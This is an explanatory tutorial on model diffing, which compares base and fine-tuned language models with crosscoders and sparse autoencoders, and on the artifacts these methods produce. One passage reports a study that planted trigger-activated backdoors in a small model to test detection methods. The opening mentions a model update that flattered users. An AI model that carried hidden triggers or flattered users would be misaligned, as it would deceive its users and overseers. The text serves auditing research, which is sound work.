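# Telling real fine-tuning changes from method artifacts when comparing base and tuned models

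## What is being compared, and what would count as a real change?

Model diffing is the study of what differs inside two related language models, usually one model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that developers use to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. Safety training might build a new way of recognising dangerous requests, or it might only strengthen a signal that was already there. Researchers have several methods for telling such cases apart, but each can report changes that the training never made.

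### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular text. A researcher can therefore compare two models' weights without choosing any text, but a comparison of their activations depends on the text they were given.

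Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. For each token, the model carries a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector at any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,304 numbers. Researchers often record it at the middle layer, where they expect the richest content.

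Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned to predict huge amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with example answers, and training makes those answers more probable. In preference-based fine-tuning, people or another model judge which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can do either while training far fewer numbers. It keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 2,304 by 2,304 matrix, a rank-16 adapter trains about 74,000 numbers instead of about 5.3 million. The change to W then spans at most 16 directions whatever the training data were, so finding a low-rank change when comparing weights reflects the use of LoRA rather than the data.

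Here "base model" means the model before a given round of fine-tuning, and "tuned model" means the model after it. The terms are relative, so a chat model, which is a base model tuned to follow instructions in dialogue, becomes the base model when someone tunes it further.

### Why compare two models at all

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version avoids most of the work of explaining a whole language model from scratch. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its changes to be limited in scope and easier to study. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) add a practical motive in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*. They open with an OpenAI model update that flattered users to an absurd degree, and ask whether examining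 the internal changes could have caught the problem before release. They use the common image of the chat persona as a mask on a strange creature, and propose to study only the mask.

Comparing the base and tuned models might reveal changes that ordinary testing misses. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that standard evaluations cover only the abilities and tendencies their designers thought of. A change may also be too slight to show in the generated text. *Diff Mining* (2026) rests on the idea that small shifts in next-token probabilities can reveal such a change.

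The premise that tuning changes little is still unproven. Many earlier studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already has, but Minder and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive. Dumas and colleagues add that base models probably also flatter and mislead occasionally, in which case tuning changes how often and when they do it.

### Why activations are hard to read

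Most of the 2,304 numbers do not stand for just one concept. A single neuron (one number inside a layer) often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space of activations, and that these directions overlap.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a small example of superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Three arrows of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and each represents one concept. If only the first concept is present, at strength t, measuring along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths, so two dimensions can hold three concepts. If all three concepts are equally present, the arrows cancel to zero, which is the same result as when none is present.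 The scheme therefore works as long as concepts rarely occur together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can also respond to several concepts when there are enough dimensions for each concept to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to undo the overlap. It approximates an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, called a latent, has a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds to the sum. The word "feature" is best kept for the concept that a latent is meant to capture. Training pushes the sum towards the original activation. In the classic version, it also penalizes the total activity of the latents so that few are active at once.

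Take an invented activation of only three numbers, (2.0, 3.1, 4.0), and a dictionary of four latents:

| Latent | Direction | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Question | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Cooking | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Request for something harmful | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

Twice the first direction plus five times the last gives (2, 3, 4). The missing 0.1 is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Setting French to 2, question to 3.1 and cooking to 4 would reproduce the activation exactly, but the total activity would then be 9.1 instead of 7. With all but the smallest penalties, the training objective therefore favours the harmful request over the French question about cooking. The choice between these descriptions depends on the penalty, which is part of the SAE, and can't be made from the three numbers alone.

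### One concept, two strengths

Suppose the activation above came from a chat model and the harmful-request reading is correct. Given the same text, the base model has the activation (2.0, 0.6, 0.8), which is French at a strength of 2 plus harmful request at a strength of 1. The harmful-request concept is therefore five times as strong in the chat model as in the base model.

A method that sorts concepts into "in both models" and "only in the chat model" would misrepresent this one with either label. The "in both" label hides the fivefold increase, which may be what safety training achieved. If the method instead chooses "only in the chat model", it ignores the base model's 1, and a reader will conclude that training created the concept. Subtracting the activations does not solve this by itself. Apart from the small remainder, the difference is (0, 2.4, 3.2), four times the harmful-request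 direction, and it would be the same if the concept had gone from 0 to 4 instead of from 1 to 5.

This mistake has happened in practice. Dumas and colleagues first compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for both models, and found thousands of latents that looked unique to the chat model. When they measured how much each latent explained in either model, they found that most were present in both, at different intensities.

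Reporting a ratio is better than reporting a label, but the ratio needs a baseline. Minder and colleagues observed that activations in the chat model have larger norms overall. If tuning made every shared concept 1.2 times as strong, a ratio of 1.2 for one concept would not show a change specific to that concept. Tuning might also change when the model uses a concept without changing the concept's strength.

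### Four claims

"Tuning changed this feature" can mean any of four things:

1. The two models differ here.
2. This fine-tune caused the difference.
3. The feature is new, and not an old one reused.
4. The difference affects behaviour.

**The two models differ here.** This claim needs the least evidence, only a measured difference that holds up on fresh text. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained pairs of LoRA variants from each of five models on random subsets of data, chosen without regard to the trait under study. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which variant had produced them, with a score of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Two fine-tuned models can therefore be told apart even when the difference between their training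 data is arbitrary. The study is small, but it is enough to show that near-perfect separation is weak evidence for any more specific claim.

**This fine-tune caused the difference.** This claim usually means that the behaviour taught in training is responsible, rather than the prompts, the format, or the mere fact of more training. It is trivially true in a broader sense if one round of training is all that separates the models. Testing the narrower claim requires a matched control, a model tuned by the same recipe on the same prompts but without the behaviour in question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training, pairs all but one of its harmful datasets with a control that differs only in the answers. Overall, the controls barely shifted behaviour, so the shifts in the other models can be attributed to the answers. In the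 invented example, the rise from 1 to 5 would be weak evidence for the claim if a model tuned on harmless conversations showed it too.

**The feature is new.** Supporting this claim requires searching the base model for the concept, using a method that would have found it if it were there, and finding nothing. A missing dictionary entry is not enough, because the direction that carries a concept can rotate during tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, dictionary methods cannot currently distinguish a feature that tuning introduced from one that the model merely represents differently. Minder and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which cannot separate new latents from old ones that have become active on different texts.

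Another approach is to rebuild the tuned model's abilities from base-model parts. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) does this for models tuned to reason at length. Its hypothesis is that tuning may teach a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already perform. If the rebuilt version recovers most of the tuned model's performance, reuse is the more likely explanation. If it does not, the tuned model may have learned something new, or the rebuilt version may have used the wrong parts.

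**The difference affects behaviour.** Only an intervention can show this. A researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model runs (steering), removes it, or copies it from one model into the other, and observes the output. Besides the pairs above, Zolfaghari tuned one variant of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, and found a direction that separated the two almost perfectly. Steering along it raised and lowered the rate of wrong answers with no consistent pattern. In six of the seven runs the net change was within the sampling noise, and in the examples Zolfaghari inspected, strong steering often reduced the text to repeated fragments. The experiment leaves open whether the direction affects behaviour.

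These claims can be true or false in almost any combination. Raising an old concept from 1 to 5 might be enough to make a model refuse, which would be a change in behaviour with no new feature. A new latent might also have no effect on the output. Shi and colleagues make similar distinctions for features in a single model, where reading a property from the activations, recovering its exact direction, and changing behaviour through it each need separate evidence.

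### Where false findings come from

One source of artifacts is the decomposition method. In the toy example, the penalty determined which of two accounts of the same numbers the method produced, and the same thing happens at scale. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two true features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two. Such an objective can favour splitting features into pieces that correspond to nothing in the data. Human interpretation is a weak safeguard because people see patterns easily. In an older experiment described in the same survey, annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of a language model, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences.

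The choice of comparison model or text can also mislead. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted backdoors in a small model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two of their results looked like backdoor detections when the base model was the only comparison, but the controls showed that they were not. In one, a trigger-finding method ranked the correct trigger at or near the top of its list. It ranked the trigger just as high for the control, which had seen the trigger in training but had no backdoor.

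The wording of the test questions matters in the same way. The direction that separated Zolfaghari's two variants almost perfectly scored only 0.52 to 0.59 on reworded questions, barely above guessing. It depended largely on the wording, but testing it only on the original questions would have made it look like a direction for dishonesty.

The last source is the way researchers make their test models. To check a method, they need a model whose change they know, so they plant a behaviour by fine-tuning, typically on a narrow and uniform set of examples. The result is called a model organism. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning leaves unnaturally strong traces. Even on random web text, a model tuned on false facts about baking cakes differs from its base in a direction recognisably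 related to cooking. The kind of broad tuning that produces chat models left minimal traces or none that they could detect. A method can therefore do very well on planted behaviours but find little in an ordinary chat model.

The suspected cause of the traces is overfitting, because every training example shares a theme and the model can lower its training error by always signalling that theme. Mixing in unrelated text weakened the traces, and even one unrelated document for every ten on the theme made a significant difference. In Llama 3.2 1B, one of the three models tested, that ratio removed the traces almost entirely, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

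## How does a crosscoder find differences between two models?

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on two models at once, here a base model and a chat model. It has a single dictionary of latents, and each latent has one decoder vector per model. This vector is the direction the latent adds to that model's reconstructed activations, and its length indicates how much the latent contributes to that model. Training a separate SAE on each model would produce two unrelated dictionaries, whose latents are difficult to match because SAE training is partly random.

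Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). Much of their work follows concepts through the layers of a single model, and comparing two models is a second use. They hoped such comparisons could make safety audits easier by letting auditors focus on what changed, as programmers do when they review a new version of a program. They presented their results as preliminary.

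### One set of activities, two reconstructions

Both models read the same text. At each token, the researcher records the activation of each model at the same layer. Call the base model's activation x and the chat model's activation y. The crosscoder's encoder turns this pair into a single activity for each latent. For latent number i, the activity is

fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · x + vᵢ · y + tᵢ)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are learned vectors, one for each model. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The number tᵢ is a learned threshold, and the maximum sets negative results to zero.

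Two decoders then reconstruct the two activations from the same activities:

x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢ bᵢ + r

ŷ = Σᵢ fᵢ cᵢ + s

The vector bᵢ is the latent's decoder vector for the base model, and cᵢ is its decoder vector for the chat model. The sum Σᵢ runs over all latents. The decoders add the learned constant vectors r and s at every token. The hats mark x̂ and ŷ as approximations.

In the invented example from the previous section, the harmful-request concept had a strength of 1 in the base model and 5 in the chat model, and French had a strength of 2 in both. A crosscoder could store this with two latents, leaving the constants r and s at zero:

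| Latent | Activity | Base decoder vector | Chat decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Request for something harmful | 5 | (0, 0.12, 0.16) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |

The reconstructions are (2, 0.6, 0.8) for the base model and (2, 3, 4) for the chat model. The harmful-request latent has the same activity, 5, in both sums. The reconstructions differ only because the latent's decoder vector has length 0.2 for the base model and 1 for the chat model.

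Both models share the latent's activity, so its contribution is five times as large in the chat model on every text. A single latent therefore couldn't represent a change in which tuning taught the model to apply an old concept to new kinds of text.

### What training rewards

The crosscoder learns its vectors and constants by minimising the average of this loss over many tokens:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖bᵢ‖ + ‖cᵢ‖)

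The double bars mean the length, or norm, of a vector. The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors for the base and chat models. The last term is the L1 penalty, which keeps most latents inactive, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

In the example, the base error is zero. The chat error is 0.1, the part of (2.0, 3.1, 4.0) that the dictionary misses, so its square is 0.01. French contributes 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty sum, and the harmful request contributes 5 × (0.2 + 1) = 6. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.01 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.11.

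The penalty includes the decoder lengths because training could otherwise halve the penalty, without changing the reconstructions, by halving every activity and doubling every decoder vector. When the lengths are included, this rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged, so the length of one decoder vector is informative only relative to the length of the other model's vector.

Adding the two lengths separately was a deliberate choice over the more obvious option of treating the two vectors as one long vector and taking its length, √(‖bᵢ‖² + ‖cᵢ‖²). For the harmful-request latent, the sum of lengths is 1.2 and the combined length is about 1.02. Deleting the short base vector would reduce the sum by 0.2 but the combined length by only about 0.02, so the sum pushes short vectors toward zero much more strongly. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025)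 reports that the sum encourages latents that belong to only one model and that the combined length does not produce them.

The crosscoder's tendency to find model-exclusive latents therefore comes partly from its loss. In the example, deleting the base vector would reduce the penalty by 0.01 but add 1 to the squared error, so the vector would be kept. With a large enough λ, deleting it would lower the total loss, and the latent would look chat-only even though the base model has the concept. Later work found this artifact in practice.

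### The relative decoder norm

Researchers summarise the two lengths in a score called the relative decoder norm. Minder and colleagues define it as

½ × (1 + (‖cᵢ‖ − ‖bᵢ‖) / max(‖bᵢ‖, ‖cᵢ‖))

The score is 0 if the chat vector has zero length, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if the base vector has zero length. For a latent with a base length of 0.12 and a chat length of 1.2, the difference is 1.08. Dividing by the larger length gives 0.9, and adding 1 and then halving gives a score of 0.95.

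Some researchers use a simpler ratio, the chat length divided by the sum of both lengths. The table gives both scores for three invented latents and for the harmful-request latent:

| Latent | Base length | Chat length | Relative decoder norm | Simpler ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Base-only | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Chat-only | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
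| Harmful request | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if it scores from 0 to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9 to 1. Latents in the gaps get no label. The harmful-request latent scores 0.9, just enough to count as chat-only, although the base model also has the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength. So even with a perfectly trained crosscoder, these thresholds could label a concept chat-only when tuning only strengthened it.

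The two formulas rank latents in the same order, but they need different cut-offs. At a score of 0.9, the base vector is one-fifth as long as the chat vector under the first formula and one-ninth as long under the simpler one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the scale by putting the base length in the numerator of the simpler ratio, so a score near 1 means the latent is base-only.

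The whole distribution of scores that Minder and colleagues plotted shifted to the right because Gemma's chat model has larger activations overall. This can be corrected by rescaling the activations first. For example, the public code *crosscoder model diff replication* multiplies each model's activations by a constant so that both have the same average length. This removes uniform growth from the comparison, but would also prevent anyone from studying that growth.

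### Three peaks

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic chat model, and its base model. They expected any model-specific latents to show what the model had learned or forgotten during fine-tuning. When they plotted the relative norms, the latents fell into three clear groups, one for each model and one shared. Each model had between four and five thousand latents of its own, about 0.4% to 0.5% of the dictionary.

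Some of the base-only latents were consistent with forgetting, because they represented human-assistant conversations that conflicted with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. One was active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at which latents were active there.

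A few days later, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at the middle layer. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on 400 million tokens, half from the Pile (a large public text collection) and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M (a collection of conversations with chatbots). They left out the marker token at the start of each text because its activation is often unusually large and might have disrupted training.

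On average, 81 latents were active per token, about 0.5% of the dictionary. The reconstructions explained about 77% of the variance in the activations, so any effect of tuning in the remaining 23% or so would be missing from the list of latents.

Kissane and colleagues also inserted the reconstructions into the running models and measured how well the models still predicted the next token. In both models, the reconstructions avoided about 95% of the damage caused by setting the activations to zero. The remaining loss was 0.49 for the base model and 0.45 for the chat model, so the crosscoder had left out information that the models use.

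The three groups appeared again, but with about 225 latents specific to the chat model and 60 specific to the base model. Kissane and colleagues could not say whether this difference came from Gemma or from their training setup. At Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents for each model. They then built artificial activations from known sets of shared and exclusive concepts. The three groups appeared there too, but the number of exclusive latents for each model followed the true proportions. They concluded that the equal numbers in their real comparisons probably came from their models or training setup, not from crosscoders in general.

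When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ordinary text without chat transcripts, they found about 20% fewer exclusive latents. The number of chat-only latents is therefore a poor measure of how many concepts tuning added, because it also depends on the text used to train the crosscoder.

### Giving both models the same tokens

Chat models normally receive conversations in a template, a fixed format with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Kissane and colleagues found that Gemma's official template often breaks the base model. If they had used it for both models, some of the differences might have come only from the base model handling an unfamiliar format badly.

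If only the chat model had received the template, the same question would have followed different tokens in the two models. Activations depend on the preceding text, so they would have differed even if the models had identical weights. The crosscoder could not have separated this effect from the effect of tuning.

Kissane and colleagues therefore gave both models the same plain text, with the labels "User" and "Assistant" in place of the official markers. They acknowledged that some chat-specific concepts might be active mainly on the markers they had removed. Minder and colleagues later included Gemma's markers and used a different sparsity rule, and 40% of their chat-only latents were active mainly on those markers. Researchers who omit the markers can therefore miss much of what distinguishes the chat model, but if they include them, they have to allow for the base model's difficulty with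 the format. Running the comparison in both formats would show which latents depend on the template, but not whether those latents reflect tuning or the base model's difficulty.

### Same length, different direction

A latent with two equally long decoder vectors scores 0.5 whether or not they point the same way, so researchers also compute the vectors' cosine similarity, (bᵢ · cᵢ) / (‖bᵢ‖ ‖cᵢ‖). It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

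In the running example, the harmful-request vectors have a cosine of 1 because the base vector is a shorter copy of the chat vector. Suppose another latent has the base vector (1, 0, 0) and the chat vector (0, 1, 0). Its relative decoder norm is 0.5 and its cosine is 0. The latent activates on the same texts for both models, but they represent it in different directions. Later layers may use it differently, or they may have adapted to the new direction, in which case the output could stay the same.

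Lindsey and colleagues found that almost all shared latents in the Claude comparison had closely aligned vectors. They took this as a sign that these latents represent the same concept and have the same function in both models. A few thousand had a very low or negative cosine. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the tuned model used these old concepts in new ways, but they did not investigate further. Kissane and colleagues also found mostly aligned vectors, with a few notable exceptions, among Gemma latents that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 on the simpler ratio.

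Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested the idea on their artificial data by rotating the directions of shared concepts between the two models. Larger rotations produced lower cosines, so the measure responds to this kind of change. In real models, latents with low cosines tended to be specific, often responding to a single token, while exclusive latents were active more often and harder to interpret. Looking only at exclusive latents would therefore miss the possible changes that low cosines reveal.

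### The 2024 reading of exclusive latents

A chat-only latent has a base decoder vector of zero, so it contributes nothing to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model. The base model might still have the latent's concept, either in the part of its activations that the crosscoder fails to reproduce or under another latent. The zero vector is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning introduced the concept, although that was a natural hypothesis from the early results.

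In Gemma, Kissane and colleagues thought that one base-only latent was active when an assistant begins its reply, and that a chat-only latent was active at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply. The two latents concern nearly the same moment in a conversation, and the team suggested that tuning might delete old representations of the dialogue and replace them. A commenter on their post offered another explanation for a base-only latent. If tuning made the concept active all the time, the crosscoder could move it into the chat decoder's constant, where it isn't penalized. The concept would then seem to have disappeared from the chat model even though it was present at every token.

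Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found similar pairs in Anthropic's models. The exclusive latents they could interpret on the base side resembled those on the tuned side and were active in similar contexts, such as chatbot behaviour. They suggested that tuning might have adjusted existing concepts. For example, a base model might represent an assistant refusing a request, while the tuned model's version also activates on the human's prompt. When they simulated this with artificial concepts that the two models shared but rarely activated on the same inputs, the crosscoder represented each one with separate latents exclusive to each model. A change in when a model uses a concept can therefore look like one concept disappearing and another appearing.

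*Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), from a project at the research training programme MATS, describes a second crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B and a more direct test, a score called "base uselessness". For each latent, the researchers trained a scaling factor that made the latent as useful as possible for reconstructing the base model's activations. The score is the negative logarithm of that factor, so a high score means that the latent helps very little. Latents that scored above 4, which corresponds to a scaling factor below about 0.02 if the logarithm is natural, seemed very interpretable. Unlike the relative decoder norm, this score is based on the base model's own activations, so it can show when a latent labelled chat-only also helps reconstruct them.

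## Why do some crosscoders report new features that the base model already has?

An L1 crosscoder can give a latent a base decoder vector of length zero, which marks it as chat-only, even though the base model has the concept. Dumas and colleagues began to suspect this when most of the chat-only latents in their first crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B looked like noise. In the full paper on that work, Minder and colleagues trace the false labels to two effects of the L1 penalty. In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty shrinks a base decoder vector to zero even though it was useful for reconstruction. In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared concept into two latents, one for each model.

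### Complete Shrinkage

Suppose both models store a concept along the same direction, with a strength of 0.9 in the base model and 1.5 in the chat model. One latent represents it, and the penalty weight λ is 2. The latent contributes its activity times the length of its decoder vector to each reconstruction. Call this product p for the base model and q for the chat model. The L1 penalty charges for the same two products, so the concept's share of the loss is

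(0.9 − p)² + 2p + (1.5 − q)² + 2q

The two decoder lengths can change independently, so training can minimise the terms in p and the terms in q separately. For a concept of strength s, the slope of (s − p)² + 2p is 2(p − s) + 2, which is zero when p = s − 1. The same formula gives q = 0.5 in the chat model. In the base model it would give p = −0.1, but a length can't be negative, so the loss is lowest at p = 0.

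The latent now has a relative decoder norm of 1 and counts as chat-only, although the base model has the concept at 60% of its strength in the chat model. Decoder lengths proportional to the true strengths would have given a relative norm of 0.7, which is in the unlabelled gap between shared and chat-only. Deleting the base vector gives a lower loss, because leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction adds 0.81 to the squared error, while reproducing it in full would add 1.8 to the penalty.

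With other penalty weights, the contribution is s − λ/2, or zero if s is smaller than λ/2. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same result for ordinary SAEs, where the penalty subtracts a constant amount from every concept and eliminates the weakest ones. In a crosscoder, this also distorts the comparison between the models, because subtracting the same amount from two unequal numbers changes their ratio. With λ at 2, strengths of 1.4 and 2.0 would become 0.4 and 1.0, and the relative decoder norm would rise from 0.65 to 0.8. The L1 penalty can therefore exaggerate a change without reducing any vector to zero.

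In real text, a concept's strength varies from token to token. The base vector then becomes zero if the concept's average strength in the base model is at most λ/2. This average includes only tokens where the latent is active, and gives more weight to those where it is more active.

The concept's 0.9 is still in the base model's activations. It ends up in the base reconstruction error, where a researcher can look for it.

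### Latent Decoupling

Suppose a shared concept has an activity of 3 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model. A single shared latent adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the L1 penalty sum. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only latent and a chat-only latent, both with an activity of 3. These add 3 × (1 + 0) and 3 × (0 + 1), which also total 6. The reconstructions are identical too, so the loss is the same.

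A single shared latent saves a dictionary entry when both models use a concept on the same texts, but leaving it out can save an entry when they use the concept on partly different texts. For example, a refusal concept might be active in both models when someone refuses a request, in only the chat model on dangerous requests, and in only the base model on complaints about bad service. An accurate dictionary would have three latents: one shared, one chat-only and one base-only. An L1 crosscoder can reach the same loss with just the chat-only and base-only latents, by making both active on the shared texts as well.

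| Text | Models using the concept | Penalty sum, three latents | Penalty sum, two latents | Active latents, three-latent version | Active latents, two-latent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone refuses | Both | 6 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Dangerous request | Chat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Complaint about service | Base | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The two-latent version frees a dictionary entry without increasing the training loss. Its chat-only latent is accurate for dangerous requests but misleading for ordinary refusals, where the base model has the concept too. This account fits a simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in which shared concepts that rarely appeared in both models at once were learned as pairs of latents, each exclusive to one model.

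Minder and colleagues looked for such pairs in their Gemma crosscoder by comparing the chat vectors of chat-only latents with the base vectors of base-only latents. They found 109 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and measured how often one latent in a pair was highly active while the other was not. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. In other pairs, their activity overlapped substantially, as the two-latent solution would predict.

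The pairs that never activate together are evidence of a real change, because the two models seem to use the same direction on different texts. The crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, so close pairs account for only a small part of them. But Latent Decoupling can also occur without a close pair, when several base latents jointly reproduce what the chat-only latent represents. A search for pairs would miss these cases.

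### Limiting the number of active latents

The proposed remedy is to limit how many latents can be active instead of penalizing their total size. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced a way to do this across a batch of tokens. If the batch has n tokens and the limit is an average of k latents per token, training keeps the nk largest values in the batch and sets the rest to zero. For example, with four tokens and k = 2, it keeps eight values, so a complicated token might get five of them and a simple one none.

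The crosscoder of Minder and colleagues ranks each latent by its activity times the sum of its two decoder lengths. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. Barez and colleagues explain that this stops the result for one token from depending on which other tokens are in the batch.

The new rule removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage because it doesn't penalise the length of a kept latent's decoder vectors. In the first example, training would minimise (0.9 − p)² + (1.5 − q)², giving contributions of 0.9 and 1.5 and the correct score of 0.7.

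It also discourages Latent Decoupling, because the shared refusal latent takes one of the nk places, while the base-only and chat-only pair takes two, leaving one fewer for other concepts. Each latent in the pair also ranks with a value of 3, compared with 6 for the shared latent, so it is more likely to be dropped. This protection is incomplete because the accurate three-latent version still needs an extra dictionary entry. In a small dictionary, the need for that entry could outweigh the saving in active latents.

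Dumas and colleagues expect other rules that directly limit the number of active latents to work about as well, because such rules don't penalize strong activation, whereas an L1 penalty does so even when the concept is important.

### Measuring a latent in both models

To check whether these artifacts occur in practice, Minder and colleagues needed a measure that did not rely on the base decoder vector. Their test, Latent Scaling, measures how much of a latent's chat decoder vector is present in each model's activations.

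Let f(t) be the latent's activity at token t, c its chat decoder vector, and z(t) the activation that the latent should help explain. The test finds the number β that minimises

Σₜ ‖β f(t) c − z(t)‖²

Expanding the square gives

β² ‖c‖² Σₜ f(t)² − 2β Σₜ f(t) (c · z(t)) + Σₜ ‖z(t)‖²

The last term doesn't depend on β. Setting the slope of the other two to zero gives

β = Σₜ f(t) (c · z(t)) / (‖c‖² Σₜ f(t)²)

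Suppose the latent's activity is always 0 or 1 and its vector c has length 1. Suppose also that, at each token, the target either contains the concept at strength α or doesn't contain it. Then β is α times the share of the latent's active tokens at which the target contains the concept.

The researchers compute β once with the base model's activations as the target and once with the chat model's, then divide the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that it is equally present in both. The base β alone would be harder to interpret because, due to superposition, a latent that really is chat-specific can overlap with other concepts in the base model, which would make its base β larger than zero.

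The ratio depends on both the strength and the frequency of a concept in each model. For example, a latent might be active on ten tokens, with the concept at strength 1.5 in the chat model on all ten. The ratio is 0.6 if the base model has the concept at 0.9 on all ten, but also if it has the concept at 1.5 on six and lacks it on the other four. A researcher therefore can't tell from the ratio alone whether tuning strengthened the concept or made the model use it more often.

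### Separating the two artifacts

The overall ratio can show that a latent is falsely labeled chat-only, but not why. Minder and colleagues therefore apply the same formula separately to two parts of each activation, the reconstruction and the reconstruction error.

The **reconstruction ratio** uses the complete reconstructions as targets, x̂ for the base model and ŷ for the chat model. A high ratio means that other latents already supply the concept to the base reconstruction, which indicates Latent Decoupling.

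For the **error ratio**, the targets are the parts of the activations that remain after subtracting the constant and the contributions of every latent except the one under test. In the notation used for the crosscoder, they are

base: x − r − Σₖ fₖ bₖ

chat: y − s − Σₖ fₖ cₖ

where the sums leave out latent i, the one under test. Leaving it out matters, because otherwise a latent that did its job perfectly would leave nothing in the chat error for the test to find. A genuine chat-only latent should have a β near 0 in the base error and near 1 in the chat error. A high ratio means that the base model has some of the concept but no latent is reproducing it, which is the sign of Complete Shrinkage.

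The two ratios separate the causes in the earlier examples. In the shrinkage example, the latent contributes 0.5 to the chat reconstruction and nothing to the base reconstruction. With this latent left out, the errors contain the full strengths, 0.9 and 1.5. Dividing each by 0.5 gives β values of 1.8 and 3, and so an error ratio of 0.6. This is the true relation between the models, which the decoder lengths had hidden. In the decoupling example, the base-only latent reproduces the concept perfectly, so none of it remains in the base error, but the two reconstructions contain the concept equally.

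| Chat-only latent | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete Shrinkage example | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Latent Decoupling example | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal chat-specific latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real latents rarely give such clean results, so the researchers call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The exact cut-offs are a judgement. One L1 latent, active on complex ethical questions, had an error ratio of 0.197 but narrowly missed the second cut-off with a reconstruction ratio of 0.59. The researchers still found it interesting enough to describe.

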